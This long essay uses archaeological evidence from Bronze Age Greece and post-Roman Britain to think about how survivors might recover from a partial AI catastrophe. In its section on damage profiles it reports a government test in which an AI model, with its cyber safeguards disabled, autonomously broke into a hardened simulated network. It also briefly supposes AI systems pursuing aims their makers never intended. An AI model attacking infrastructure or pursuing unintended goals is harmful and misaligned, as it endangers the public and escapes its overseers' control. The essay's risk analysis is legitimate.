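# Recovering from a partial AI catastrophe: the evidence from past collapses

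## What collapse, recovery and a partial AI catastrophe mean

A partial AI catastrophe is a disaster, caused by AI systems or by the people who use them, that destroys much of civilization's capacity but leaves many people alive and free to rebuild. No such disaster has happened, so researchers who want to know how survivors would fare look, among other places, at societies that collapsed long ago, such as Greece after about 1200 BC, Britain after Roman rule, and the Maya cities of Mexico and Central America. After some collapses, people stopped writing, throwing pots on a wheel or building in mortared stone, but kept farming and working metal. What they lost, what they kept and how long the lost practices took to return provide only indirect evidence about recovery from an AI catastrophe. Writers also use "collapse" and "recovery" to mean several different things.

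### Collapse

Most later writers start from the definition the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter gave in 1988. Middleton (2017) quotes it in full in *Introducing Collapse*, a survey of how scholars and journalists use the word. Tainter defines collapse as a political process, "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Rapid means within a few decades. Significant means the society loses a substantial part of its political structure; Tainter classes smaller or slower losses as weakness and decline. Established means the society had held its level of complexity, or had been climbing towards it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore excludes the Carolingian Empire, which he considers a failed attempt at empire building.

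Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, lists the usual traits of a complex society: social ranks, specialised occupations, central control, law, monuments and literature, trade, the flow of information between centre and periphery, and a single political unit over a large territory. In a collapse, these traits disappear or decline steeply, and several of them leave remains that archaeologists can find.

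Tainter's requirement that a collapse happen within a few decades is hard to apply. The Classic Maya are one of his three main cases, but their states broke down over about two centuries, from roughly AD 800 to 1000, while new states were forming in Belize and northern Yucatan. The requirement fits a single Maya kingdom better than the whole region.

Jared Diamond, one of the best-known popular writers on collapse, counts a drastic fall in population alone as a collapse. Middleton points out that archaeologists and historians seldom do, except in cases such as the native peoples nearly wiped out by European colonisation. A plague that killed a third of a country's people but left its government and industries running would be a collapse by Diamond's definition but not by Tainter's. For a question about AI, the more useful definition is close to Tainter's, with the economy added: a rapid,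 lasting loss of a society's political and economic complexity, which need not involve mass death. The definition includes the economy because a technical civilization could lose its power stations even if its parliaments survived.

Governments can fall without a collapse. Between AD 235 and 284 Roman armies made one general after another emperor, and the empire split into three states until one of them, Aurelian, reunited it. In the fifth century the western half broke into several kingdoms and stayed divided, which is why historians call the later episode a collapse.

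Mass death is also distinct from collapse. The Black Death killed perhaps half the people of fourteenth-century Europe, but the European states survived. On Hispaniola, the Taino population fell from more than three million in 1492 to a tiny fraction of that within a few decades, and the islanders' political organisation and language largely disappeared. The Taino died under foreign conquest, which also removed their rulers, so the two cases suggest that the number of deaths alone does not determine whether a society collapses.

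Extinction is more extreme still. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes it from two other permanent outcomes, irreversible civilizational collapse and the permanent loss of human influence over the future. The paper argues that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of any of the three. Because people live in many places and circumstances, an argument for extinction has to explain why all of them would fail to adapt. By the paper's account, a catastrophe falls short of all three outcomes if humans survive, keep or can restore enough of civilization's capacity, and can still influence the future.

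### Recovery

Recovery is the return of a named capacity, such as population, government, output, literacy or industry, to its earlier level. A claim of recovery can be checked only if it names the capacity. After the Black Death, Europe's population eventually passed its earlier level, while its states had kept developing throughout and had little to recover. No later government ruled all the territory of the western Roman Empire, but the people who inherited Roman culture kept reusing and reworking it. How long Rome took to recover therefore depends on whether the question is about the tax system, the population or the Latin language.

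The starting point matters as much as the capacity. The archaeologist Joyce Marcus compared the growth and break-up of early states in several regions and noticed that specialists disagree about which condition is normal. Those who dig in ancient Mexico and its neighbours tend to choose the 200-year spells of large, unified states, while those who read Mesopotamian texts tend to choose the long spells of small rival cities. A region that settled down as a dozen independent cities would look recovered to the second group and collapsed to the first. The start date matters too, because a recovery counted from the first Maya failures, around 800, is two centuries longer than the same recovery counted from the last.

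Archaeologists use a narrower term, regeneration, for the return of states, cities and other complex institutions after a collapse. Bennet Bronson, writing about East and Southeast Asia, sorted cases by what the rebuilders knew of the old society. In "template regeneration", enough writing and memory survive for people to copy the old state closely. China's successive dynasties are the best example, and the explanation Middleton reports is that many people could read and detailed historical records were available. In "stimulus regeneration", people have only ruins or folk memories of a grander past, which may be quite wrong but prompt them to build something of their own. Bronson calls it false regeneration when a new complex society grows up on the same ground with no historical link to the old one. Counting every later city as a recovery would wrongly include these cases.

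Sienicki and Sienicki note that civilizational recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies. A society that regained reliable electricity but never rebuilt the advertising industry would have recovered one capacity and lacked another, and most people would probably care more about the electricity.

### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in the hands

Template regeneration depends on writing, which conveys only part of what people know. A bread recipe lists the weights of the ingredients and includes an instruction such as "knead until smooth and elastic". A first-time baker cannot tell from that instruction when to stop, but can learn by feeling the dough alongside an experienced baker. The recipe is codified knowledge, which people have set down in texts, drawings, software or data. The feel for the dough is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and demonstration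 and which written instructions do not fully convey.

Some disasters destroy written instructions, while others kill the people who have the skill to follow them. If a library fire destroys the recipes, the bakers can write new ones. An epidemic may instead kill the bakers, and people who have only the recipes would then spoil many loaves before they learned to bake. That would take a few weeks and some flour. Learning to make vaccines or high-voltage transformers this way would take far more time and material, and the materials wasted on failed attempts may already be scarce.

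### Four damage profiles

An AI disaster could come from a system that pursues aims its makers never intended, a person who uses AI as a weapon, or an organisation that deploys it carelessly under pressure from competitors. For the people who have to rebuild, the cause matters less than the damage profile, meaning which people, infrastructure, skills, records and institutions the catastrophe destroys and which it leaves. Four profiles cover most of the possibilities. All four assume that no hostile AI remains in control afterwards, because survivors who faced one would have quite different odds of recovery.

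| Profile | People | Infrastructure | Skills | Records | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Infrastructure fails | Most live | Out of action for months or longer | Intact at first | Paper at hand, digital files out of reach | Under strain |
| B. Many die | Heavy losses | Standing, short of staff | Gone where the experts died | Intact | Short of staff |
| C. Both | Heavy losses | In ruins over wide areas | Gone where the experts died | Partly gone | Broken in places |
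| D. AI systems are lost | Most live | Standing, but parts stop without AI | Weak before the failure | Intact | Standing, but unable to do some of their work |

In **Profile A**, infrastructure fails but most people survive. A large part of the world loses electricity for months or longer, along with the industry and transport that depend on it. A vast cyberattack might cause this, or governments might shut down networks to stop an attack or a runaway AI system.

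The main reason to take a partial AI catastrophe seriously now is a test that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how three OpenAI models performed against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in and the hardest such network the institute had built. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to hold for much longer.

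The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe what members of the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had found that the model could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The later result goes beyond that finding because the December network followed many of the best defensive practices, although nobody was actively defending it.

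It also supports a rating that OpenAI had given its own models. OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Causing a blackout across several continents would take much more than this capability, because an attacker would have to disable many separately run systems and keep them down while engineers worked to restore them. The test didn't measure whether a model could do that, since it simulated only one company, Zero Energy.

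Officials are nonetheless preparing for attacks on physical systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November, in *Cyber chief*, that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC has seen so far have increased since September but exploit no new weaknesses. Officials already advise deliberate disconnection on a small scale. *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (Plumb, 2026) describes a guide from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its allies, which advises organisations to build isolation points into the systems that run physical equipment so that they can contain an attack and keep delivering essential services.

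In **Profile B**, many people die but the infrastructure survives, as in an AI-assisted pandemic. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI released models under stricter biological safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little training make biological weapons. The Black Death is an encouraging precedent for governments but a weaker one for industry, because most medieval Europeans worked the land and a surviving farmer could take over a dead neighbour's field. An accountant who survived a modern pandemic could not take over a power station's control room within a few months.

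**Profile C** combines the two, as in a war that AI helps start or escalate. The American and Chinese governments evidently took this danger seriously, since in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In this profile, survivors would have to repair machinery with fewer people who understood it, and perhaps without the manuals.

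In **Profile D**, people come to rely on AI systems, their own skills decline, and then the systems become unavailable. This requires no deaths or broken machinery, and much of the damage happens gradually beforehand, while everything appears to work. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if essential institutions depend on the same models or the same computing infrastructure, they may fail together instead of one at a time. How far human skills are declining is a separate empirical question.

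One profile can lead to another. A long power failure would also shut down the data centres, causing profile D wherever skills had already weakened. If food and water then ran short, the situation would start to resemble profile C.

### Why archaeology bears on the question, and its limits

Researchers cannot experiment on a whole civilization, so they study past collapses, the only cases in which societies lost complex institutions long enough ago to follow their descendants over many centuries. Excavated houses, tools and rubbish preserve traces even of people who wrote nothing, which helps when writing itself disappeared. Where direct remains are missing, researchers use a proxy, a measurable trace that stands in for something they cannot observe. For example, they use lead in sediment to track metalworking and the number of radiocarbon dates to track population. Contrary to the popular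 picture, many archaeologists agree from this evidence that collapse hurt rulers and elites most. Tainter judged that dark ages were for most people "only slightly less luminous" than the periods before them.

There are few well-studied cases of collapse, and comparative works reuse the same ones. Middleton tabulates the examples in eight such works published between 1988 and 2012, and the Classic Maya appear in all eight. The cases also vary widely, from the Roman Empire to two small Norse communities in Greenland, whose inhabitants left in an orderly way, according to recent research. Middleton doubts that such different cases are comparable at all, which is a good reason to distrust any average recovery time drawn from them.

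Materials also survive unevenly, since fired clay, stone and metal last while cloth, timber and paper mostly rot. Elites leave more behind than farmers do, so a period after a collapse can look empty because its people built in wood and buried little. Middleton gives the modern example of Detroit, whose population fell from nearly two million in the 1950s to about 714,000, mainly because people moved away as work disappeared. An archaeologist looking at the abandoned houses could wrongly blame a plague. Estimates of ancient population are also uncertain, since they usually come from applying a researcher's preferred formula to houses or graves.

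The last limit, and the most serious for a question about AI, is that no earlier industrial society has collapsed, so there is no direct precedent to study. Roman observes that the modern world is far more complex than any historical example. In the ancient cases, most people were farmers who could still feed themselves after the state collapsed. In a rich country today, only a few percent of people farm, and they depend on factories elsewhere for diesel, fertiliser and spare parts. Ancient collapses were also regional, so neighbours often kept skills that one area had lost. An AI catastrophe might leave no such neighbours. However, modern survivors would start with mass literacy, enormous numbers of printed books and a great deal of refined metal, advantages that the Mycenaeans did not have.

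## Excavations in the Aegean: writing lost and regained, 1200 to 700 BC

The Mycenaeans, Greek speakers who ruled the mainland and Crete from palaces in the thirteenth century BC, lost writing when those palaces fell. Their descendants went without it for roughly 400 years, then learned to write again with a different script. Greek farmers, potters and sailors kept working throughout, and smiths began to work iron. Archaeologists can date many of these changes separately, which makes Greece a good place to study how unevenly a society loses and regains skills.

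### The palaces and how they fell

Each palace ran a small state. *Demographic and Domestic Economic Change in Early Greece* (Sarah Murray, 2017) finds clear evidence for about a dozen of them. The palace at Knossos, on Crete, claimed the wool of around 100,000 sheep, passed it to teams of women who made cloth in return for rations, and sent the cloth away, probably to trade. Greece needed trade because bronze is made from copper and tin, which rarely occur in the same place. *Are civilizations destined to collapse?* (Linkov, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2024) traces the copper to Cyprus and the tin to Turkey or Central Asia. The same trade network linked Greece to Egypt, Assyria, Babylonia, the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey, and Ugarit, a port on the Syrian coast.

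Between about 1220 and 1170 BC much of this network collapsed. The historian Bret Devereaux (2026), in *Collections*, places the fall of nearly all the Greek palaces between 1200 and 1180, the burning of Ugarit around 1190 and the end of the Hittite Empire by about 1170. Some towns survived. People kept living in Athens throughout, and at Tiryns, in southern Greece, the palace fell but the town around it shrank slowly. Specialists still argue about the causes, but most now accept some combination of drought, war, unrest and migration.

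### What Greece lost and what it kept

Archaeologists know about the losses mainly because things that were common before 1200 stop turning up. They have found no palaces built after the destructions and no later tablets in Linear B, the script palace clerks used to write Greek. *Navigating the precipice* (Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues, 2025) points out that the *wanax*, the supreme ruler in the tablets, also disappeared from political life.

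Murray knows of no evidence that anyone went on making luxury goods after the palaces fell, and of no later workshop on the old scale. Production of ordinary goods spread out. About 15% of known sites from the last century of the palaces have traces of industry, compared with 35% from the period that followed, apparently because villages that had got their pots and cloth from elsewhere now made their own.

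Vocabulary also shrank, and only 40 of the specialised job titles in Linear B lasted into Homer's poems, which took shape several centuries later. The words for potter and bronzesmith survived, while those for shipbuilder, wheelwright and perfume-boiler dropped out of the language. But losing a word did not necessarily mean losing the skill. Homer's heroes travel by ship, and twelfth-century potters painted seafaring scenes. *Societies in Transition in Early Greece* (Knodell 2021) includes some of them.

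The settlement record shows the most dramatic decline. Murray identified 296 settlements from the last palace century, 134 from the next period and 90 from the one after that. In the southern Argolid, a peninsula in southern Greece, surveyors confirmed 27 late Mycenaean sites but only one from the period after about 1050 BC.

For most people, daily work changed less than these figures imply. They still farmed, spoke the same language and kept the names of many of their gods. Much of Greece had never had a palace, and *The collapse of palatial society in LBA Greece and the postpalatial period*, Middleton's doctoral thesis, warns against looking for continuity only in the areas that had. *The Dark Age of Greece* (Snodgrass 1971), a classic and fairly gloomy account, describes poor, isolated communities that knew they had lost skills, but still concludes that the population was continuous from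 the Mycenaeans to the later Greeks.

Some crafts even improved. According to Saylor (2013), a university course handout, Greek potters adopted a faster wheel around 1000 BC, probably from Anatolia, and by 900 they were producing the precise patterns of the Geometric style. Smiths learned to work iron, whose ores are far more widespread than tin, and iron gradually replaced bronze. Murray is drawn to the idea that early adopters were already profiting from trade in ore or finished iron between about 1050 and 900 BC. Greeks therefore took up a major new technology during the centuries when they were poorest and had no writing.

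### Why Linear B vanished

Linear B had about 90 signs for syllables and many more for commodities such as wheat, oil and chariots, which suited it to book-keeping. The tablets list sheep, rations, land and workers, and excavators have found no letters, laws or poems among them. Specialists comparing handwriting have identified a few dozen writers at Pylos, a palace in the south-west, and perhaps a hundred at Knossos. All seem to have worked for the palaces. The effective population for writing, meaning the number of people who could learn it from one another, was therefore tiny, although Greece had hundreds of thousands of inhabitants.

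When a palace burned, its clerks lost their employer and the stores they had been counting. A village potter's accounts were too short to need a clerk, so nobody had a reason to employ one or train a successor. One generation without pupils would have been enough for knowledge of the script to die out.

This explanation depends partly on what survived. The clerks wrote on damp clay, which usually lasted only where a fire baked it, and they may also have written letters and stories on leather or papyrus that later rotted. However, Mycenaeans also painted Linear B on storage jars, which survive well, and they stopped doing that too. If people outside the palaces had used writing for their own purposes, some would probably have scratched a name on a pot in the following centuries, as Greeks often did once they had an alphabet.

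Neighbouring scripts fit the same pattern. Hittite clerks kept the royal archives in cuneiform, which disappeared from Anatolia with the empire. The hieroglyphs that Hittite kings had carved on public monuments stayed in use in the small successor states. On Cyprus, where people had put signs on many kinds of everyday object, a syllabic script survived the collapse and was later used to write Greek. Three scripts are too few to prove a rule, but in both places the scripts that survived were those used outside a central archive.

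### How writing came back

Ancient World Magazine's *Why study Dark Age Greece?* describes the Greek alphabet as completely unrelated to Linear B and places the first known Greek alphabetic writing in the eighth century BC. Greeks borrowed their letters from the Phoenicians, traders from cities such as Byblos, Sidon and Tyre on the coast of modern Lebanon. The Phoenician alphabet had 22 letters, all consonants, and Greeks used several unneeded ones to write vowels. A learner now had to memorise about two dozen signs, far fewer than a palace clerk had needed for Linear B.

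The new script also had far more uses. Early writers put owners' names on cups, dedications on gifts to gods, and verse on pottery. A jug from Athens, made around 740 BC, carries a line about a prize for the best dancer. Knodell calls the change a "media revolution". People who didn't work for a king now had reasons to write, so the skill no longer depended on a single employer.

Writing had returned, but palace book-keeping had not. Eighth-century Greeks could not have read the old Linear B tablets, which remained unreadable until 1952, when Michael Ventris deciphered the script and showed that its language was Greek. The people who regained writing were largely descended from those who had lost it, and Ventris's discovery helped to discredit an old theory that the Greeks had arrived as invaders after the palaces fell.

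The length of the gap is uncertain because archaeologists date most early inscriptions by the style of the pot. In *Social Change across the End of the Aegean Bronze Age*, Kotsonas (2025) describes recent proposals to revise the period's chronology as important but debatable. If the pottery is older than the usual dates suggest, Greece went without writing for less time.

The Greeks regained writing by adapting the Phoenician alphabet, but a worldwide disaster might leave no such neighbour to learn from. Mass literacy makes the loss of writing unlikely today, so a better modern comparison for Linear B is a specialised skill that only a few organisations pay anyone to learn.

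### Less trade, or fewer people?

Foreign goods became rare in Greece after 1200. The traditional explanation is that trade routes broke down, but a smaller population would also have bought less. Murray tried to separate the two explanations by estimating imports per person.

That requires a population estimate, and Murray used two methods. For the palace period, she multiplied fifteen centres by 60 hectares each and 200 people per hectare, which gives 180,000 townspeople. Adding two and a half country people for each townsperson gives a total of about 600,000. For 1000 BC, she worked backwards from about two million Greeks in the fourth century, assuming growth of 0.3% a year, and reached about 330,000. For the comparison, she rounded the average over the two middle periods to 300,000.

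| Period (approximate dates BC) | Population | Imports found | Imports per 100,000 people | Exports found | Exports per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last palace century (1300–1200) | 600,000 | 209 | 35 | 9,600 | 1,600 |
| After the palaces (1200–1050) | 300,000 | 111 | 37 | 3,700 | 1,233 |
| Protogeometric (1050–900) | 300,000 | 77 | 26 | 100 | 33 |
| Geometric (900–700) | 800,000 | 448 | 56 | 2,350 | 294 |

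Murray concludes that imports per person stayed roughly steady, at a low level, and that the number of Greeks fell far more than their contact with the outside world did. Her figures support this well for the first period after the palaces but less well for the next, the Protogeometric. After she adjusts for the periods' different lengths, Protogeometric imports per person are 30% to 40% below the palace level, depending on the chronology. That estimate rests on only 77 objects from more than a century, so a few lucky excavations could change it.

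The population estimate matters even more. At a growth rate of 0.25%, Greece would have had 440,000 people in 1000 BC, and Murray allows that the true figure could have been over 500,000 if growth began slowly. With 500,000 people, imports per person would have been less than half the palace level. Some archaeologists doubt that the population fell much. Lin Foxhall suggests that surveyors often fail to recognise Protogeometric pottery, and Alexander Mazarakis Ainian suggests that most houses of the time were too flimsy to leave remains. John Papadopoulos thinks people simply spread out. If the doubters are right, trade per person did collapse. Murray replies that they offer no numbers and no better explanation for why so much less of everything survives from these centuries. She has the stronger case on population, since most recent estimates put the fall at between a half and two-thirds,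 but her result for trade is no more certain than that range.

Exports, however, fell too steeply for any plausible change in population to explain, with only about 100 Greek objects from Protogeometric times found abroad. Nearly all known exports are pots, so trade in cloth, animals or slaves could have left no trace. Murray still thinks the structure of the economy had changed, because households making things for themselves had little surplus to sell. An earlier paper, *Negotiated Peripherality in Iron Age Greece* (Morris 1996), dates a reduction in contact with the Near East to around 1050, which fits the low Protogeometric figures better than it fits a sudden break in 1200.

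### Ten capacities and their different timetables

The historian Ian Morris (2005) reviews the Greek collapse and recovery under ten headings, from towns to living standards. Because the headings are separate, nobody has to choose one date for the recovery of Greece. The evidence for each looks roughly like this:

| Morris's heading | After the palaces fell | By about 700 BC |
|---|---|---|
| Towns | Largest had perhaps 1,000–2,000 people around 1000 BC | Growing |
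| Tax and rent | Palace levies ended | No return to the palace system |
| Monuments | Very few large buildings | Temples from the eighth century |
| Elite power | No supreme ruler | Local aristocrats |
| Recording information | No writing | Alphabet, with wider uses than Linear B |
| Trade | Imports halved, exports later almost vanished | Imports above the palace level, exports about a quarter of it |
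| Crafts | Luxury workshops ended, potting and metalwork continued | Fine pottery and metalwork, but no known large palace-style workshops |
| Military power | Palace forces ended | Forces of small city-states |
| Scale | Palace states broke up into local communities | Small city-states forming |
| Living standards | Probably lower, but hard to measure | Probably rising |

The figure for towns comes from Morris (2005), *The growth of Greek cities in the first millennium BC*. For comparison, Murray cites one estimate of about 6,400 people for Mycenae at its height. Total population recovered sooner than the towns did. At Murray's growth rate, it regained its level in the palace period around 800 BC.

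Morris argues that these changes fit a pattern of punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods of little change alternate with short bursts. In another working paper, Morris (2005) traces the argument back to Snodgrass, who saw a deep depression from about 1100 to 800 and then rapid growth in the eighth century. Critics in the 1990s preferred a gradual recovery. Writing, temples and pictures of people cluster in the eighth century, as Morris would expect. Iron and the faster wheel came much earlier, which supports the critics' view for crafts. Murray's counts cannot show which view is right, because her Geometric period covers two centuries and the counts would be the same whether imports rose steadily or all at once.

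Her counts of bronze objects also show how a proxy for wealth can mislead. They rise fourteenfold, from 1,500 in Protogeometric times to 21,300 in Geometric times. Much of the increase comes from a new custom of leaving small bronze figurines at sanctuaries, where archaeologists were likely to find them. Bronze may have become more plentiful, but the counts are not evidence that wealth grew fourteenfold.

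### Can a network model explain the collapse?

Greece collapsed along with the region around it, and some researchers think connections within the region were the reason. They describe the collapse as a synchronous failure, in which several stresses arrive at once and make each other worse. Drought cuts harvests, so rulers have less grain to tax and less to feed their soldiers. Hungry people rebel or leave, and some turn to piracy, which disrupts the trade that could have brought in food. Every city that falls adds to the number of people on the move. Letters from Ugarit, whose king begged Egypt for grain and asked the Hittites for troops, fit parts of this account. But the order of events is too uncertain to check each step.

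Linkov and colleagues modelled how such a failure could spread. They represented the region as a network of ten places, joined by 21 strong political ties and 27 strong trading links. In their model, a place fails if it has fewer than two political ties to surviving places or loses more than about two-thirds of its trading links. They removed every combination of one to four places and counted how many others failed.

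The network withstood most of these shocks. Removing a single place did no further damage in eight of ten cases and brought down only one other place in each of the remaining two. Removing a pair did no further damage in 27 of the 45 possible cases. The whole network collapsed in two cases, when the Hittites were removed with Egypt and when they were removed with Ugarit. The researchers dismiss the first case because Egypt never fully collapsed. They consider the second historically plausible because the Hittite Empire and Ugarit both fell at around the right time.

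The result depends heavily on the model's rules. Linkov and colleagues judged the network too robust when survival required only one political tie, and when it required three, the network collapsed before they had removed anything. They chose two because only that setting gave an interesting answer, so the model cannot show how fragile the real network was. The links also came mainly from a book by the archaeologist Eric Cline, a co-author of the paper, so the model is not independent evidence for his account of the collapse.

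The model also fits the known history poorly in places. In the Hittite and Ugarit scenario, Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia all eventually fall, although in reality all three survived. The researchers are somewhat encouraged that these three fail last. Greece fails only after Ugarit in the model, whereas Devereaux puts Ugarit's destruction after the fall of the first Greek palaces. Murray's figures raise another problem. If imports per person held up after 1200 BC, the loss of trade links is a weak explanation for the fall of the palaces. However, the periods she compares are too long to rule out a short interruption.

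Galaitsi and colleagues, all five of whom were on the earlier team, restate the finding without adding a new model. More usefully, they list the different ways individual cities ended. Attackers destroyed Ugarit, while residents abandoned the Hittite capital before it was destroyed. At Hazor, in what is now Israel, only the elite quarter burned, which suggests a revolt. A network model that treats every failure as a loss of links cannot distinguish between these endings.

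### Why some neighbours did better

The most useful cases for studying recovery are the survivors that the model gets wrong. Cline (2024) compares eight societies in *Resilience and Rebirth*, an excerpt from his book *After 1177 BC*. He judges that Assyria and Babylonia were resilient, that Cyprus and the Phoenician cities transformed themselves, and that the Hittites and Mycenaeans collapsed almost completely. Egypt stayed intact at first, then lost its foreign territory and split between rival rulers. Small Neo-Hittite states carried on in northern Syria, including one at Carchemish under a branch of the old royal family.

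Scholars have offered a different explanation for almost every survivor. One is modularity, where the parts of a state can function alone. Hittite kings had let relatives and vassals run much of their empire, so Carchemish could continue without the capital. Another is adaptation. Assyria turned from trade to conquest, and the Phoenicians took over business that Ugarit had left behind. A third is location. Farmers in Egypt and southern Mesopotamia watered their fields from great rivers, so they depended less on local rain.

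It is easy to find a strength in any state once you know it survived. Modularity may have helped Carchemish, but it plainly was not enough by itself. Mycenaean Greece was modular too, with a dozen or so palace states that mostly ran their own affairs, and it lost more than anyone. The cities of Canaan were just as separate, and most collapsed while their Phoenician neighbours prospered.

Adaptation is even harder to judge fairly, since people tend to call a change an adaptation only when it works. The Egyptians responded sensibly to drought in Canaan by extending dry farming, but they lost Canaan anyway. The judgment also depends on when it is made. Assyria shrank for nearly two centuries before it began to expand again in the ninth century BC, so a historian writing in 1000 BC would have had good reason to call it a failure.

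Location is a better explanation, because someone could have checked it before the collapse. Devereaux observes that the damage was worst in Greece, Anatolia and the Levant, where crops relied on rain, and lighter where farmers used irrigation. The exceptions include Assyria, much of which relied on rain, and Cyprus and the Phoenician coast, which also relied on rain but recovered faster than Greece. A fair test of all three explanations would score each society on how it stood in 1250 BC, without looking at what happened next, and then compare the scores with the outcomes. Even then, the result could easily be due to luck, because there are only eight societies, and they all traded with one another and suffered many of the same shocks.

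## Post-Roman Britain: finds and pollution records that disagree

Only a few hundred palace clerks had used the writing that Greece lost, but some of the skills that Britain lost after Roman rule had served almost every household. Rome governed most of the island from AD 43 until about 410, and by the fourth century even country people used wheel-made pots and boots with iron nails in the soles. Within two or three generations, hardly anyone in the lowlands had either. Historians who work from such objects see one of the worst losses of everyday skill in British history. But a 2025 study of a core of river mud from Yorkshire suggests that people there kept making metal, at a steady or rising rate, for more than a century after Roman government ended.

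### The case for severe loss

The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome*, argues that entire industries disappeared, leaving a much simpler economy. His best evidence is the potter's wheel, which British potters gave up in the early fifth century and did not use again for almost 300 years. Taste might explain some other losses, since people who no longer cared about looking Roman had less reason to build in mortared stone. But potters used the wheel because it let them make thin-walled pots quickly, not because it looked Roman.

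Ward-Perkins also compares post-Roman Britain with pre-Roman Britain. In the decades before AD 43, southern Britons imported wine and pottery from Gaul (roughly modern France), struck silver coins and sold their own pottery across whole regions. None of this turns up reliably in the fifth and sixth centuries. He dates its return to about 700, when silver coins, imported pots, a large pottery industry at Ipswich and trading towns such as London and Southampton appear. By his account, southern Britain took three centuries to return to its Iron Age level of complexity, well below its Roman level.

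The historian Robin Fleming, in *Recycling in Britain after the Fall of Rome's Metal Economy* (2012), concludes that most people were "profoundly poor" for three or four generations. *Scavenging Iron from the Ruins of Roman Britain* (2025), a blog post that quotes her article at length, reports that British smelters made more than 2,200 tons of iron a year in the second and third centuries. The few fifth- and sixth-century smelting sites typically contain only a few kilograms of slag, the waste from smelting. People turned to scrap. At Bath, they hacked the lead clamps out of the temple stonework before the building collapsed around 450. Coffins and hobnailed boots, which both needed nails, went out of use. Fleming's *The ritual recycling of Roman building material* (2018) adds that people in lowland Britain made most of their lead and copper-alloy objects from old Roman metal.

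*The Material Fall of Roman Britain, 300-525 CE* (2021), by Robin Fleming of Boston College, lists skills that largely disappeared, including smelting, quarrying, plank making, tanning, commercial butchery, horticulture and building in stone. Some people still smelted iron, since even a few kilograms of slag prove that somebody knew how, and a Historic England report describes smelting waste from Essex that dates from the sixth or early seventh century. Britain lost most of its iron output but kept the skill in a few places, whereas it eventually lost even the skill of making pottery on a wheel.

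Quarrying is harder to classify. Harvard Gazette's *Medieval recycling* (2010) reports Fleming's finding that builders took virtually all the stone for early churches from Roman ruins until the eleventh century. This doesn't prove that nobody could have quarried stone, because few people had reason to when so much cut stone was available. Salvage helps survivors at first but can delay the return of the industry it replaces.

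One review of Fleming's book, *The Material Fall of Roman Britain, 300–525 CE* (2023), finds it centred on Roman things and suggests that "a change rather than a fall" might describe the period better. That criticism is fair for masonry, since most households had never had a stone building, but less convincing for pots and nails, which ordinary households used every day and then had to do without.

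### How a skill dies when its customers disappear

Fleming's explanation, as Esmonde Cleary (2022) describes it in a review of *The Material Fall of Roman Britain, 300–525 CE*, starts with taxes. The Roman state collected precious metal and farm produce and moved them to its soldiers and officials. This traffic kept roads safe and carts and ships busy, and potters sent their wares along the same routes. Soldiers and landowners spent their income in towns, and small coins let ordinary people buy one pot at a time. By the late fourth century, a few very large potteries supplied much of the country and depended on these routes, the spending in towns and the small coins.

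In the decade after 400, the imperial government withdrew from Britain and stopped supplying it with coins, and the towns failed. A pottery workshop that had sold to half a province could now sell only to the nearest villages, which could not buy enough pots to support a full-time potter. The potter had to farm and had no work to offer an apprentice. Throwing pots depends largely on tacit knowledge, so when the last trained potters died, nobody nearby could teach the skill.

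Iron production was even more vulnerable, because it depended on thousands of specialists, from charcoal burners to finishing smiths, who each did one step, rather than on any secret technique. If the charcoal burners gave up, the smelters had nothing to burn. Gardens failed in a similar way. Many of the fruits, herbs and vegetables the Romans had introduced could not survive in Britain without skilled care. Once nobody was buying them, gardeners stopped growing them, and some species disappeared from the island for a thousand years or more.

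Archaeologists can see part of this sequence in the pots. Fitzpatrick-Matthews and Fleming collected what they call "slightly odd" pots from around 400 and later, which imitate standard Roman types but get something wrong. At Bestwall Quarry in Dorset, potters were still using wheels and kilns in the early fifth century, but they prepared some of their clay badly, misfired some pots and lined their last kilns clumsily. These faults point to a shortage of trained people rather than a sudden decision to stop making Roman pottery. The dating is less secure, because archaeologists date Roman pottery by the coins found with it, and after the coin supply ended they often have only the style of the pot to go on. They may therefore have dated some of these pots late mainly because they look odd.

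The loss of demand doesn't explain everything. *The Fifth Century*, a study of stamped pottery, finds very little evidence of kiln-firing after about 410 and reports that potters had abandoned even the slow wheel by around 420. A slow wheel is only a turntable, which someone who makes a dozen pots a year could afford. The study raises the possibility that settlers from across the North Sea, whose own tradition was handmade pottery, may have objected to the wheel on cultural grounds. But wheel-made pottery also disappeared in western Britain, where Roman influence lasted longest, so the settlers cannot be the whole explanation. *Fifth Century Pottery in Devon and North East Cornwall* (Bidwell 2016) reports that one local pottery industry in western Cornwall seems to have kept going throughout the century.

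Esmonde Cleary makes a more basic complaint, that the book takes the collapse of the Roman system in Britain for granted instead of explaining it. The mechanism shows how the end of the state could have ruined a potter, but not why no other buyer or ruler took the state's place.

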